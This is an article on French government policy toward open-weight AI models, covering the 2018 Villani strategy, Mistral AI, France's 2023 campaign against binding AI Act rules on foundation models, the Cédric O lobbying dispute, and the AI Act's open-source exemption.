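# French government policy on open AI models, from the AI Act negotiations to the Paris AI Action Summit and after

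## Open models and the French state before the AI Act negotiations

Since 2023 the French government has opposed binding rules on the large AI models behind chatbots and has promoted models that anyone can download. It took that position into the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, made it a theme of the AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025, and pursued it among the G7 countries in 2026. In November 2026 the Élysée, the president's office, also published a declaration on AI safety and security, the Paris Call. The policy grew out of a 2018 plan for AI research and open data, which had little to do with models.

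### What a downloadable model lets people do

An AI model of this kind is a file of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Mistral 7B, an early French model, has about seven billion weights and fits on an ordinary laptop. DG Trésor (2024), the economy ministry's Treasury department, lists it as an example of a foundation model, the usual name in 2023 for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The AI Act's term is "general-purpose AI model".

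Most people use models that run on a company's servers, and never have the weights themselves. The company sees their requests and can refuse them, close their accounts, or change or withdraw the model overnight. Anyone who has the weights can avoid this by running the model themselves. A hospital, for example, can run it on its own machines so that patient data never leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on its own examples, and keep using the result even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. This requires hardware and skilled engineers.

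An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty*, says it also requires the training code, the data unless this is impossible, and no restrictions on users. Officials use the terms more loosely. In 2023 the French government described the Bloom model as open source, although its licence forbids certain uses. The AI Act has its own legal definition, and a 2026 G7 text sorts models by degree of openness.

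Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread across mirror sites and file-sharing networks, and nobody can recall them or make their owners install a safety update, as the think tank CFG explains in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights this way in early 2023. It offered them only to researchers who applied, but within about two weeks somebody had put the file on a public file-sharing network.

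The first argument for open models is that they help competition. Training a large model costs so much that few firms can do it, and if all of them keep their weights private, everyone else has to pay them for access. With published weights, a start-up can adapt an existing model to a specialist field without negotiating a contract with a foreign supplier. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Jean-Noël Barrot, by then France's foreign minister, suggested that open source could be the only answer to competition problems in AI, because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, might not be enough (Hersey, 2025, *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues*). Open models also let outside researchers check how a model behaves without relying on the developer's account. And an organisation that runs a model itself can keep using it if the supplier,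 or the supplier's government, cuts off access. However, CFG warns that if Europe uncritically adopts Chinese open-weight models, now the most widely used, it would replace one dependency with another. Its users would still depend on a foreign laboratory to train the next version.

The case for limits rests on the safeguards a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that hosts a model trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. The company's filters and monitoring don't cover copies that others run themselves. Those copies still have the trained refusals, but a user can cheaply train them away, and CFG reports that thousands of models with their refusals removed are already in circulation. If somebody uses one to write malware, the developer never finds out. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Meta's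 forbade military use, but its models allegedly ended up in military applications anyway. Even well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safeguards while adapting it. How much any of this matters depends on the model's capabilities, since a model with little hacking ability is not much help to a hacker even without its refusals. That was a decent reply to people who wanted limits in 2023, but it is weaker now that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months on average, a figure CFG takes from the research group Epoch AI.

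### Who makes the policy, and the firms they had in mind

No single body has full control of French AI policy. In *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in the first phase of the national strategy. The president sets the direction and makes the announcements, often at VivaTech, a large annual technology fair in Paris. The auditors found that waiting for political confirmation at such events, together with complex funding rules, delayed some programmes by up to three years.

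The economy ministry handles much of the daily work on AI policy. Its enterprise directorate has housed a national coordinator for AI, with little more than a deputy for staff, since March 2020. The government moved the post there from one of the prime minister's departments because industry and the spread of AI through the economy had become larger concerns. Most of the money comes through the prime minister's investment secretariat, which runs a €54 billion plan called France 2030. Inria, the national computer science institute, coordinates research.

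France also has a junior minister for digital affairs. In 2023 this was Barrot, who served alongside Bruno Le Maire as economy minister. In November 2026 it is Anne Le Hénanff, whose title now includes AI. Molierac (2026) reported in *Souveraineté et emplois* on senators questioning her about the government's strategy. She argued to them for a French "third way" that refuses dependence on Chinese and American models, according to the summary that accompanies Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026). Barrot was making much the same argument in 2023.

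The security agencies were late to work on civilian AI models. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which advises the prime minister, includes the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The government did not create INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI models and their security, until 2025. The SGDSN and the enterprise directorate jointly steer INESIA, which links existing bodies and is not itself a legal entity. The strategy set aside €36 million for this work, but the state had committed none of it by the end of June 2025, according to the Cour des comptes. France therefore entered the AI Act negotiations with no dedicated institute for judging whether a model was dangerous, and with its AI coordinator in a directorate responsible for French industry. This probably made the government more receptive to some arguments than to others, though it doesn't settle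 why France argued as it did.

Mistral AI was the most important company. Former Meta and Google researchers founded it in Paris in the spring of 2023, and four weeks later, with no product, it had raised €105 million. Tech Monitor called this Europe's largest seed round, a start-up's first major funding. Mistral raised another €600 million in 2024. By then, according to *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* (Rojas, 2025), it was Europe's great hope against the American giants. It publishes the weights of some of its models and sells access to others.

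Mistral came out of an existing AI community in France. Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and researchers there did much of the work on LLaMA before two of them left to co-found Mistral. Meta also co-funds two of the university AI clusters that the French state supports. Hugging Face, an American company with three French founders, runs the main website where developers publish and download open models. Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory, joined this community in November 2023. Patel (2023) reported that it would have €300 million for open-source research, including €100 million each from the companies of the telecoms owner Xavier Niel and the shipping owner Rodolphe Saadé, and an undisclosed sum from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. France was therefore one of the few European countries with people who could build open models.

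### From open data to open models, 2018 to 2023

The policy began with a report on AI by Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of parliament. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked for the report in September 2017, and Villani (2018) delivered it the following March. A short version, the Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), opens with data, which it treats as the starting point of any AI strategy. Villani argued that France and Europe would not necessarily win a place in the world through a "European Google" and had to invent a model of their own.

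At the end of that month President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI over his five-year term. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, his priorities were research, opening up data, and ethical and social questions. He hoped for another €500 million of private money, according to Campus France's *Artificial intelligence*. Foreign laboratories were welcome in this plan. Macron had dinner with Yann LeCun, a French scientist who had recently run Facebook's AI laboratory, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which was about to open a research centre in France, according to the Inquirer's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research*.

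In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, traces Macron's promotion of openness in AI back to at least 2018. He ties it to a Gaullist wish for a Europe independent of Washington and Beijing, and to a decade of French support for open-source software as a means to sovereignty. He seems right about the motive, but the 2018 plan set out to open data, and downloadable models were not among its headline aims. Even opening data was secondary. The Cour des comptes found that the plan's first phase, to which the state committed just under €1.3 billion, concentrated on research and left most of the other aims aside.

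One purchase from those years, the public supercomputer Jean Zay near Paris, did later help the development of open models. It opened in 2019, and the state let researchers use it at reduced cost, or for free if they did open research, as most did. Before ChatGPT was released, an international project coordinated by Hugging Face used it to train Bloom, one of the first very large language models with public weights.

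The French government was unprepared for ChatGPT. In November 2021 it had announced a second phase of its AI strategy, aimed at spreading AI through the economy, and generative AI was not among the priorities of the research programme that officials designed then. According to the Cour des comptes, France had a single firm working on generative models at the start of 2023. The coordinator's office revised the strategy within months, and the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* records calls for generative AI "commons" among the additions.

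Macron presented the new plan at VivaTech on 14 June 2023. *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We're going to invest like crazy." The largest item was €500 million for university clusters that would train specialists and do research. The plan also included money for computing. IO+'s *France tries to claim its spot in the AI battlefield* reports €50 million to enlarge the Jean Zay supercomputer and €500 million, half of it from the EU, for a far larger one.

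The part that concerned open models was small, and reports described it differently. OpenForum Europe described it as €40 million for open-source large language models, while Digital Watch's *France Aims to Become Europe’s AI Hub* reported a big push on open-source AI. The official wording, in the French government's *France 2030* (2023), is narrower. The €40 million was for "digital commons", such as databases for training and testing models, and the state could also support large pre-trained models that their makers opened to everyone. The call later grew to €58 million. The Cour des comptes credits it with encouraging French firms to develop open foundation models, especially for images, though only €9 million had reached recipients by June 2025. The clusters ended up with €360 million instead of €500 million.

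The government gave two main reasons for spending the money. One was cultural, as open databases would reflect French and European concerns such as privacy, free expression and the French language, at a time when English dominated the field. The other was dependence on foreign partners. On stage with Macron, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Europe should not rely too heavily on its partners for so important a technology, according to the translation in French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023). Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator, later gave a similar reason in ActuIA for enlarging Jean Zay, since American and Chinese companies owned most of the computers that could train such models.

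Mensch also argued that the rules then before the European Parliament risked hampering innovation. Macron's public position was more mixed than his ministers'. He had urged the EU to pass AI rules quickly, but he said in AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023) that the worst outcome would be a Europe that invested much less than America and China and began by regulating. Le Maire was blunter: "Let's not start by regulating before investing and innovating." Earlier that month, Barrot had answered a question from Portarrieu (2023) in the National Assembly by speaking of a fair balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. He now called the Parliament's position excessive and argued that Europe urgently needed its own generative models.

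Some observers at the time disputed that regulation was the obstacle. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the nonprofit The Future Society, told Tech Monitor that Europe would not capture the AI economy's value in the long run without trust in its foundations. The consultant Cyril Vart thought the problem was money, and pointed to Inflection AI, an American start-up that had just raised $1.3 billion, more than ten times Mistral's round. He also feared that Americans would buy the champions France was preparing, which lighter regulation would not prevent.

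### How the EU makes a law

Barrot and Le Maire were objecting to a text that was not yet law. An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal separately. Once each has its own version, negotiators from both meet the Commission behind closed doors, in a meeting called a trilogue, to negotiate a single text. The Parliament and the Council must then both approve it.

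France influences EU laws mainly through the Council, where it has no veto. A law passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. Blocking one normally takes at least four governments, together representing more than 35% of the population. France has about 15%, so it needs allies, preferably large ones. It usually doesn't take part in the trilogue either, because the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all 27, on instructions that their ambassadors in Brussels agree. A government that dislikes the direction of the talks has to persuade the other ambassadors, and often circulates a non-paper, an informal document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone.

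The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly according to what people use it for. The Council settled its version in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The Parliament's version added duties for the developers of foundation models, whatever the models were used for. Macron spoke at VivaTech on the day of the vote, and the first trilogue opened that evening.

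## 2023 to February 2024: France's campaign against binding rules on foundation models

### What the Parliament had voted for

The vote on 14 June 2023 was lopsided, at 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official file on the law. For a company like Mistral the important addition was Article 28b, on foundation models. Under the text that the European Parliament (2024) later printed in the EU's Official Journal, a developer would have to do the following before releasing a model:

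- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document whatever risk remained
- check the training data for bias and unsuitable sources
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts taking part
- write documentation that would let other companies build on the model lawfully
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

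There were also duties on energy use. Makers of generative models would have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

These duties applied to every foundation model, whatever its size or purpose, and Article 28b expressly included models under free and open-source licences. But under the law's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, most open-source AI components fell outside the law, and posting them on a public repository didn't count as putting them on the market. A university group could perhaps have relied on the preamble, but Mistral probably couldn't, because a developer that charged for support, or used its software to sell other services, might count as commercial.

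France hadn't always objected to duties of this kind. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Council's draft gained obligations for general-purpose AI that people might use in high-risk systems while France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. The Czech presidency that followed went further. A presidency works for all 27 governments, so the draft doesn't prove what France wanted. But neither ChatGPT nor Mistral existed yet, and the French government didn't treat the idea as a threat.

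### The two-tier compromise and its collapse

In October 2023 the Parliament gave up on uniform rules for foundation models. At a trilogue on 24 October, negotiators moved towards two tiers, with light duties for every model and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, drafted the details. All developers would document what their models could and couldn't do and show that they respected copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess the risks they posed to society, and accept audits. The Council still wanted to let the Commission define "most powerful", while the Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

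Spain also proposed, in its plan of 7 November, that the Commission alone investigate certain breaches and be able to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Under the plan, the most powerful models would undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Spanish presidency also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France did not ask for those exemptions to be restored in its later counter-proposal.

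The compromise collapsed within days. On 9 November several governments, especially France, Germany and Italy, told the Council's telecoms working party that they opposed any rules on foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended their meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) describes growing opposition from France, which then gained German and Italian support.

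French and German officials argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. They also argued on principle that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the same argument in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He said that although people can write malware in the programming language C, nobody regulates the language, and governments instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks. He considered a language model just a more abstract tool for programming computers, and saw nothing in its behaviour that justified treating it differently.

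The compiler analogy is better than it looks, at least for the models Mistral had released by then. Mistral 7B added little to the harm its users could already do, and its makers couldn't foresee every use. But someone who wants to write malware with a C compiler has to know how, while a capable enough model supplies that knowledge, so the analogy gets weaker as models improve. It is also weakest for open models, because a developer that publishes weights can only act before the release. If the law applies only to uses, nobody has a duty to test a model before its release, the only time when testing could still change the outcome.

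### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They began by welcoming the Commission's original proposal and Spain's efforts to find a compromise, but then asked for something quite different from what Spain had drafted.

The first point was that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments wanted the law to distinguish models from the general-purpose AI systems that companies build on them, and to place binding rules on the systems. They wrote that the risks lay in the application. Fortune (2023) explained that ChatGPT would therefore come under the law's rules, but GPT-4, the model that powered it, would not.

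For the models themselves, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn in the Hiroshima process, and could also draw on Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. The codes were meant to ensure transparency, pass information to companies that built on a model, and protect the models against abuse.

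The mandatory part was the model card. Developers of foundation models would have to publish this short document for each model, with the information someone needs to understand how it works, what it can do and where it fails. The non-paper's examples are the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and adversarial testing ("red-teaming"). The governments took these from what developers already did, so a responsible company would have had little to add.

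Under the non-paper, a European AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up a system of sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and didn't correct the breaches. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of penalties. The non-paper doesn't specify how long the observation period would last. European technical standards might fill some of the gaps later.

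The governments also rejected the two-tier approach, in a single sentence that gave no reason. This is surprising, because two tiers ought to have suited Mistral: the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on American companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which summarises a Reuters report, says the governments feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only the large ones. That is a real commercial worry, though letting small developers sign up voluntarily could address it. Mistral also hoped to build models as powerful as the American ones, which would have put it in the upper tier too.

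The non-paper offered no exemption or lighter regime for models with published weights, and it used the word "openness" only once, in a phrase about competition on digital markets. It would have required a model card for "each foundation model", whether the developer sold the model or gave it away. On this point the three governments were stricter than the Parliament's preamble, which only encouraged open-source developers to publish such cards. Developers of open models would still have benefited greatly, as all developers would have, because one document would have replaced Article 28b's long list of obligations. But the lack of any specific provision for open models suggests that protecting them was not France's main aim in November 2023.

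### The objections, and what France said to them

The Parliament had already given up uniform rules in October, and now the three largest countries wanted to remove the compromise as well. "This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the two MEPs leading on the law, had already raised the possibility of leaving foundation models out of the text and handing them to a future AI body on 15 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. He said he did not want this outcome.

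Researchers objected mainly to the word "mandatory". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and argued that companies had long used ethical codes to avoid legal regulation. He was a little unfair to the non-paper, but his objection mostly stands, because the non-paper provided only for a body that could optionally check the cards and for a remote possibility of sanctions later. He also quotes a 28 November letter from AI experts to the German government, which warned that dropping foundation models could produce a weakened law and "a historic failure".

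He also argued that if the developer of a foundation model has no duty to test it, the thousands of hospitals, public agencies and small firms that adapt it have to establish whether it is safe. They know less about the model than its developer does, and each of them repeats the work. The model cards that France and its partners proposed would partly address this by giving these organisations information about the model. Whether the cards were enough would depend on how honest and detailed they were, which the non-paper left to the developers' own "best practices".

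A second group of researchers and think tanks backed the Spanish proposal as balanced, in a letter reproduced in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. They pointed out that the G7 code and the new British and American safety institutes were not regulation, and that Europe could be the first to enforce general rules on AI. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three countries of delaying the law and urged them not to give in to the technology industry's claims about innovation. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that six industry groups wrote the same day to ask for "co-regulation" and complain about unclear definitions.

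On 19 November, the Commission responded with its own draft, which kept two tiers but weakened both. Every developer would be legally required to write model cards, which the non-paper had suggested. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have extra monitoring duties, and the Commission proposed to identify these models at first by the computing power used in training. Codes of practice would help companies show that they complied. Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions in the draft.

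France's reply to its critics was more about power than safety. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, told the Sénat (2023) in December that technological domination comes before economic and political domination. He said Europe had missed the previous wave of technology, and that the best protection for its citizens, artists and journalists was to design AI in Europe according to European principles. Volker Wissing, his German counterpart, made the same case when he spoke of the "top AI league". Neither argument addresses the critics' question of who should test a model before its release, and someone could agree with Barrot about dependence and still want Mistral to run safety tests.

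### Why three large countries still needed a fourth

France, Germany and Italy represented enough of the EU's population to block the law, but they were too few governments to do so. Germany has a little under 19% of the population, France 15% and Italy about 13%. Together that is roughly 47%, above the 35% threshold for blocking.

But blocking a law also takes at least four governments. If only three oppose it, it passes even when the others represent less than 65% of the EU's population. So Germany, France and Italy needed one more country, of any size, to block the law.

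| Governments refusing | Share of EU population | Can they block the law? |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | about 34% | No, they lack both people and governments |
| France, Germany and Italy | about 47% | No, they are one government short |
| France, Germany, Italy and Malta | about 47% | Yes |
| France, Italy and Poland | about 37% | No, they are one government short |

The fourth country needed to block the law could abstain, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against in the Council's majority count. That made the threat credible in November, since any of the other 24 governments might have had doubts about some other part of a very long law.

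The position was also fragile because it depended on Germany. France and Italy together have about 28% of the EU's population. Without Germany, they would have needed at least two more governments that together represented over 7%, which in practice meant Poland or a group of smaller countries.

France and its partners had most of their influence before any vote, because a presidency is reluctant to sign a deal that the governments of the three largest member states dislike. Time was also short. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, and elections in June 2024 would replace the Parliament, so a few weeks' delay might have killed the law even if nobody blocked it. Agence Europe reports that by 27 November the Spanish negotiators, who had written the two-tier proposal, were telling MEPs that they didn't intend to go beyond codes of conduct. In under three weeks, France and its partners had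 moved the Council's negotiating position most of the way to their own.

The Parliament's negotiators also compromised by accepting the idea of a code, provided that basic legal duties accompanied it. But they insisted on binding rules on evaluation, cybersecurity and environmental standards for models with systemic risk. They suggested exempting models used in fundamental research.

### The December deal and Macron's response

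The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on Friday 8 December, after almost 40 hours of negotiation by DataEthics's count. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in two tiers, close to the Commission's November draft. They kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance and exempted developers of open models from some of the duties unless their models posed systemic risk.

France had failed to stop the law from regulating models as such, but most developers would face a much shorter list of obligations than the one the Parliament had adopted in June. They would have no general duty to bring in independent experts, run a quality management system or register a model. Some of that reduction dates from the October compromise, which France opposed, so not all of it resulted from France's campaign.

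Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal on the AI Act in Toulouse on 11 December 2023. "I think it’s not a good idea and I say it in all honesty", he said of the rules, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe was very far behind China and America and risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, while Britain would face no such restrictions. If Europe lost leaders or pioneers because of the rules, he said, it would have to revisit them. French media interpreted his remarks as a rebuke to Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner who had promoted the law and called the deal historic. The two men had been quarrelling for months over other matters.

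Events that week gave Macron's fears little support. Two days after the deal, Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, which matched or beat the model behind the original ChatGPT on many benchmarks, as Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) notes. It also announced €385 million of new funding, in a round led by the American investor Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of about €2 billion. Investors knew about the deal in Brussels and didn't seem deterred, though they may have expected a mild final text, which France's campaign had helped to secure.

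### Mistral's lobbying and the Cédric O dispute

Mistral had a well-connected advocate in Cédric O, who advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and was the junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 through his consulting company, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the chairman's introduction to a hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

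Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying on a far larger scale. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, later calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But in March 2024 it argued that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had been decisive (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). That is plausible, because a French minister has much more reason to weaken a law for a French company that might one day compete with Google than for Google itself.

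On 20 December 2023 the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised O's role with the government in the Sénat. She said he had influenced the French position on the AI Act and tried to weaken the law, to the benefit of American giants, while sitting on the committee that advised the government on AI. She cited press reports of his "spectacular" enrichment through Mistral, in which American interests were well represented. She also said he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP, the authority that checks former ministers' new jobs for conflicts of interest, and that it had earlier opposed his recruitment by the technology company Atos.

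Barrot replied that preventing such conflicts was the HATVP's job and that everyone knew how rigorous it was. He rejected the suggestion that private interests had dictated France's position, saying the government had listened to all sides and been guided only by the general interest. He didn't respond to the claim about the missing declaration, and Morin-Desailly told him that he was defending the indefensible.

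The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding of wrongdoing. A later record of the Assemblée nationale's law committee includes a question about whether the HATVP had been too permissive towards an unnamed former digital minister who became a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company.

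O gave his own account under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He said that his positions hadn't changed "one iota" between government and Mistral, and that he had always thought Europe's attitude to innovation was a huge problem. He didn't object to strict rules for risky uses, and regretted that the EU was postponing some of them, even though his new company makes AI products for children's education and would have to comply. But he said it made no sense to regulate a model because of the computing power behind it, regardless of whether people used it to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He compared this to hammers, which have no law of their own, only a law against hitting people with them. He added that Mistral could manage the heavier rules because it had raised a lot of money, but small companies starting out could not.

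The duties that France's Council presidency proposed in 2022, mostly while he was a minister, fit the view he now describes, because they depended on high-risk use. Other parts of his account are less convincing. He dated the contested rules to September 2023 and blamed the Commission for them, although the Parliament had adopted its version in June. The small companies he worries about would mostly have stayed in the lower tier, because training a model above the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Even if his opinion was the same before and after he joined the company, he would still have a conflict of interest if he stood to gain from the government adopting it.

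Mistral answered with Mensch's argument about uses, which he presented as a matter of principle. Its defenders in the French technology industry made a different argument, based on open models. According to the vendor blog HyScaler, Breton had described the nonprofit laboratory Kyutai as serving the public good. The public affairs manager of an unnamed French company responded that Mistral undoubtedly served private interests, but that the public could use its work as freely as Kyutai's.

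### February 2024: the vote and the Microsoft deal

On 20 December, after the political deal, Barrot told the senators that discussions were continuing. Over the following weeks French officials sought further changes while lawyers and diplomats turned the deal into a final text. But at the end of January Wissing announced that Germany would support the law. That left Italy as France's only possible ally among the large countries, and there was no reliable third government, let alone a fourth, to help block the law.

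On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text unanimously. France was among the last to agree. It said the EU would have to apply the law in a way that left room for competitive European models and protected companies' trade secrets. Such statements aren't binding, and governments often attach them to votes they can't win. But this one showed where France would press next, since much of the detail was still to be set out in guidelines and a code of practice.

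Twenty-four days later, on 26 February, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model, without publishing the weights. On the same day it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would offer the model to customers of its Azure cloud service and invest €15 million in the company. The deal tied Mistral to one of the largest American technology companies, after ministers had spent months arguing, with Mistral most in mind, that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on such companies.

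Microsoft's deal with Mistral is weaker evidence for the suspicions of the campaign's critics than its timing suggests, though they saw it as confirmation. The €15 million investment was about 4% of what Mistral had raised in December. It gave Microsoft no control, and Britain's competition authority concluded in May 2024 that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. A start-up that wants large corporate customers has to sell through the cloud services they use, which in Europe are usually American. The deal also doesn't show what French ministers knew in November.

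Mistral's move to closed models is more telling, and it began before the vote. On 11 December, the day Macron spoke in Toulouse, Mistral started selling access to Mistral Medium, which was better than Mixtral, and kept its weights private. The company had a sensible commercial plan to publish good models to win developers' attention and charge for the best one. It continued to publish the weights of other models. But the defence that the public could use Mistral's work as freely as Kyutai's no longer applied to its most valuable product.

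Industrial interest explains the timing of the French campaign well. France tolerated duties on general-purpose AI in 2022, when it had no company to protect, but fought them in 2023, once it had Mistral. Germany, home to Aleph Alpha, turned against them in the same month as France. Industrial interest is also consistent with the non-paper, which would have removed legal burdens from Mistral's open and closed models and included nothing that only open developers needed.

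Mistral's lobbying doesn't explain everything. Italy had no company of similar standing and signed anyway. Macron and Bruno Le Maire were already complaining in June 2023 that Europe regulated before it invested, when Mistral was a few weeks old and had no product. They seem to have believed it, and a government that blames regulation for Europe's lack of a Google needs little persuading from a lobbyist. Barrot could therefore have been sincere when he said that only the national interest counted, because he saw a strong Mistral as the national interest. This makes it impossible to tell from the outside whether the government had weighed Mistral's arguments or simply adopted them.

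Concern for open models explains France's campaign the least. French ministers did value these models, and had set aside €40 million for digital commons that June. But when France had the most influence over the law, it pushed to free all foundation models from binding rules. Its joint paper had not requested the lighter treatment of open models that emerged in December.

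## What the AI Act requires of open general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties in its fifth chapter, which covers general-purpose AI models, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Developers of open models have fewer duties, but only if their models are below a certain level of capability.

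### Who has to comply

The law defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, add a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters, or weights, so even quite small language models are covered. A model that only transcribes speech isn't covered, however much computing its training took.

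The duties fall on the provider, who is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as supplying it, and the developer is then responsible, not the repository. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a university group that publishes a model purely for research may not be covered.

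The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The duties and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026, lists four main duties for every provider:

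- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, on request
- give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their work used
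- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The Commission's reason is that publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

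To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and information on how to use it. According to the guidelines, this last item includes the model's capabilities and limitations and whatever other companies need to build it into their products. An open developer therefore publishes much of what it would otherwise have had to send to those companies. The exemption mainly spares it from preparing a file for the AI Office on the training process, the test results, and the computing power and energy used.

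The exemption is even less useful to a French company, because it never needed an EU representative. That part of the exemption only helps non-EU developers of open models, including Mistral's Chinese competitors.

### When a licence counts as open

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission says a licence fails if, for example, it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require a separate licence above 700 million monthly users.

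Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, does not qualify for the exemption either. Mistral published its weights, but companies that wanted to run it commercially had to buy a licence.

Licences can still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. Developers can also verify who is downloading a model, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

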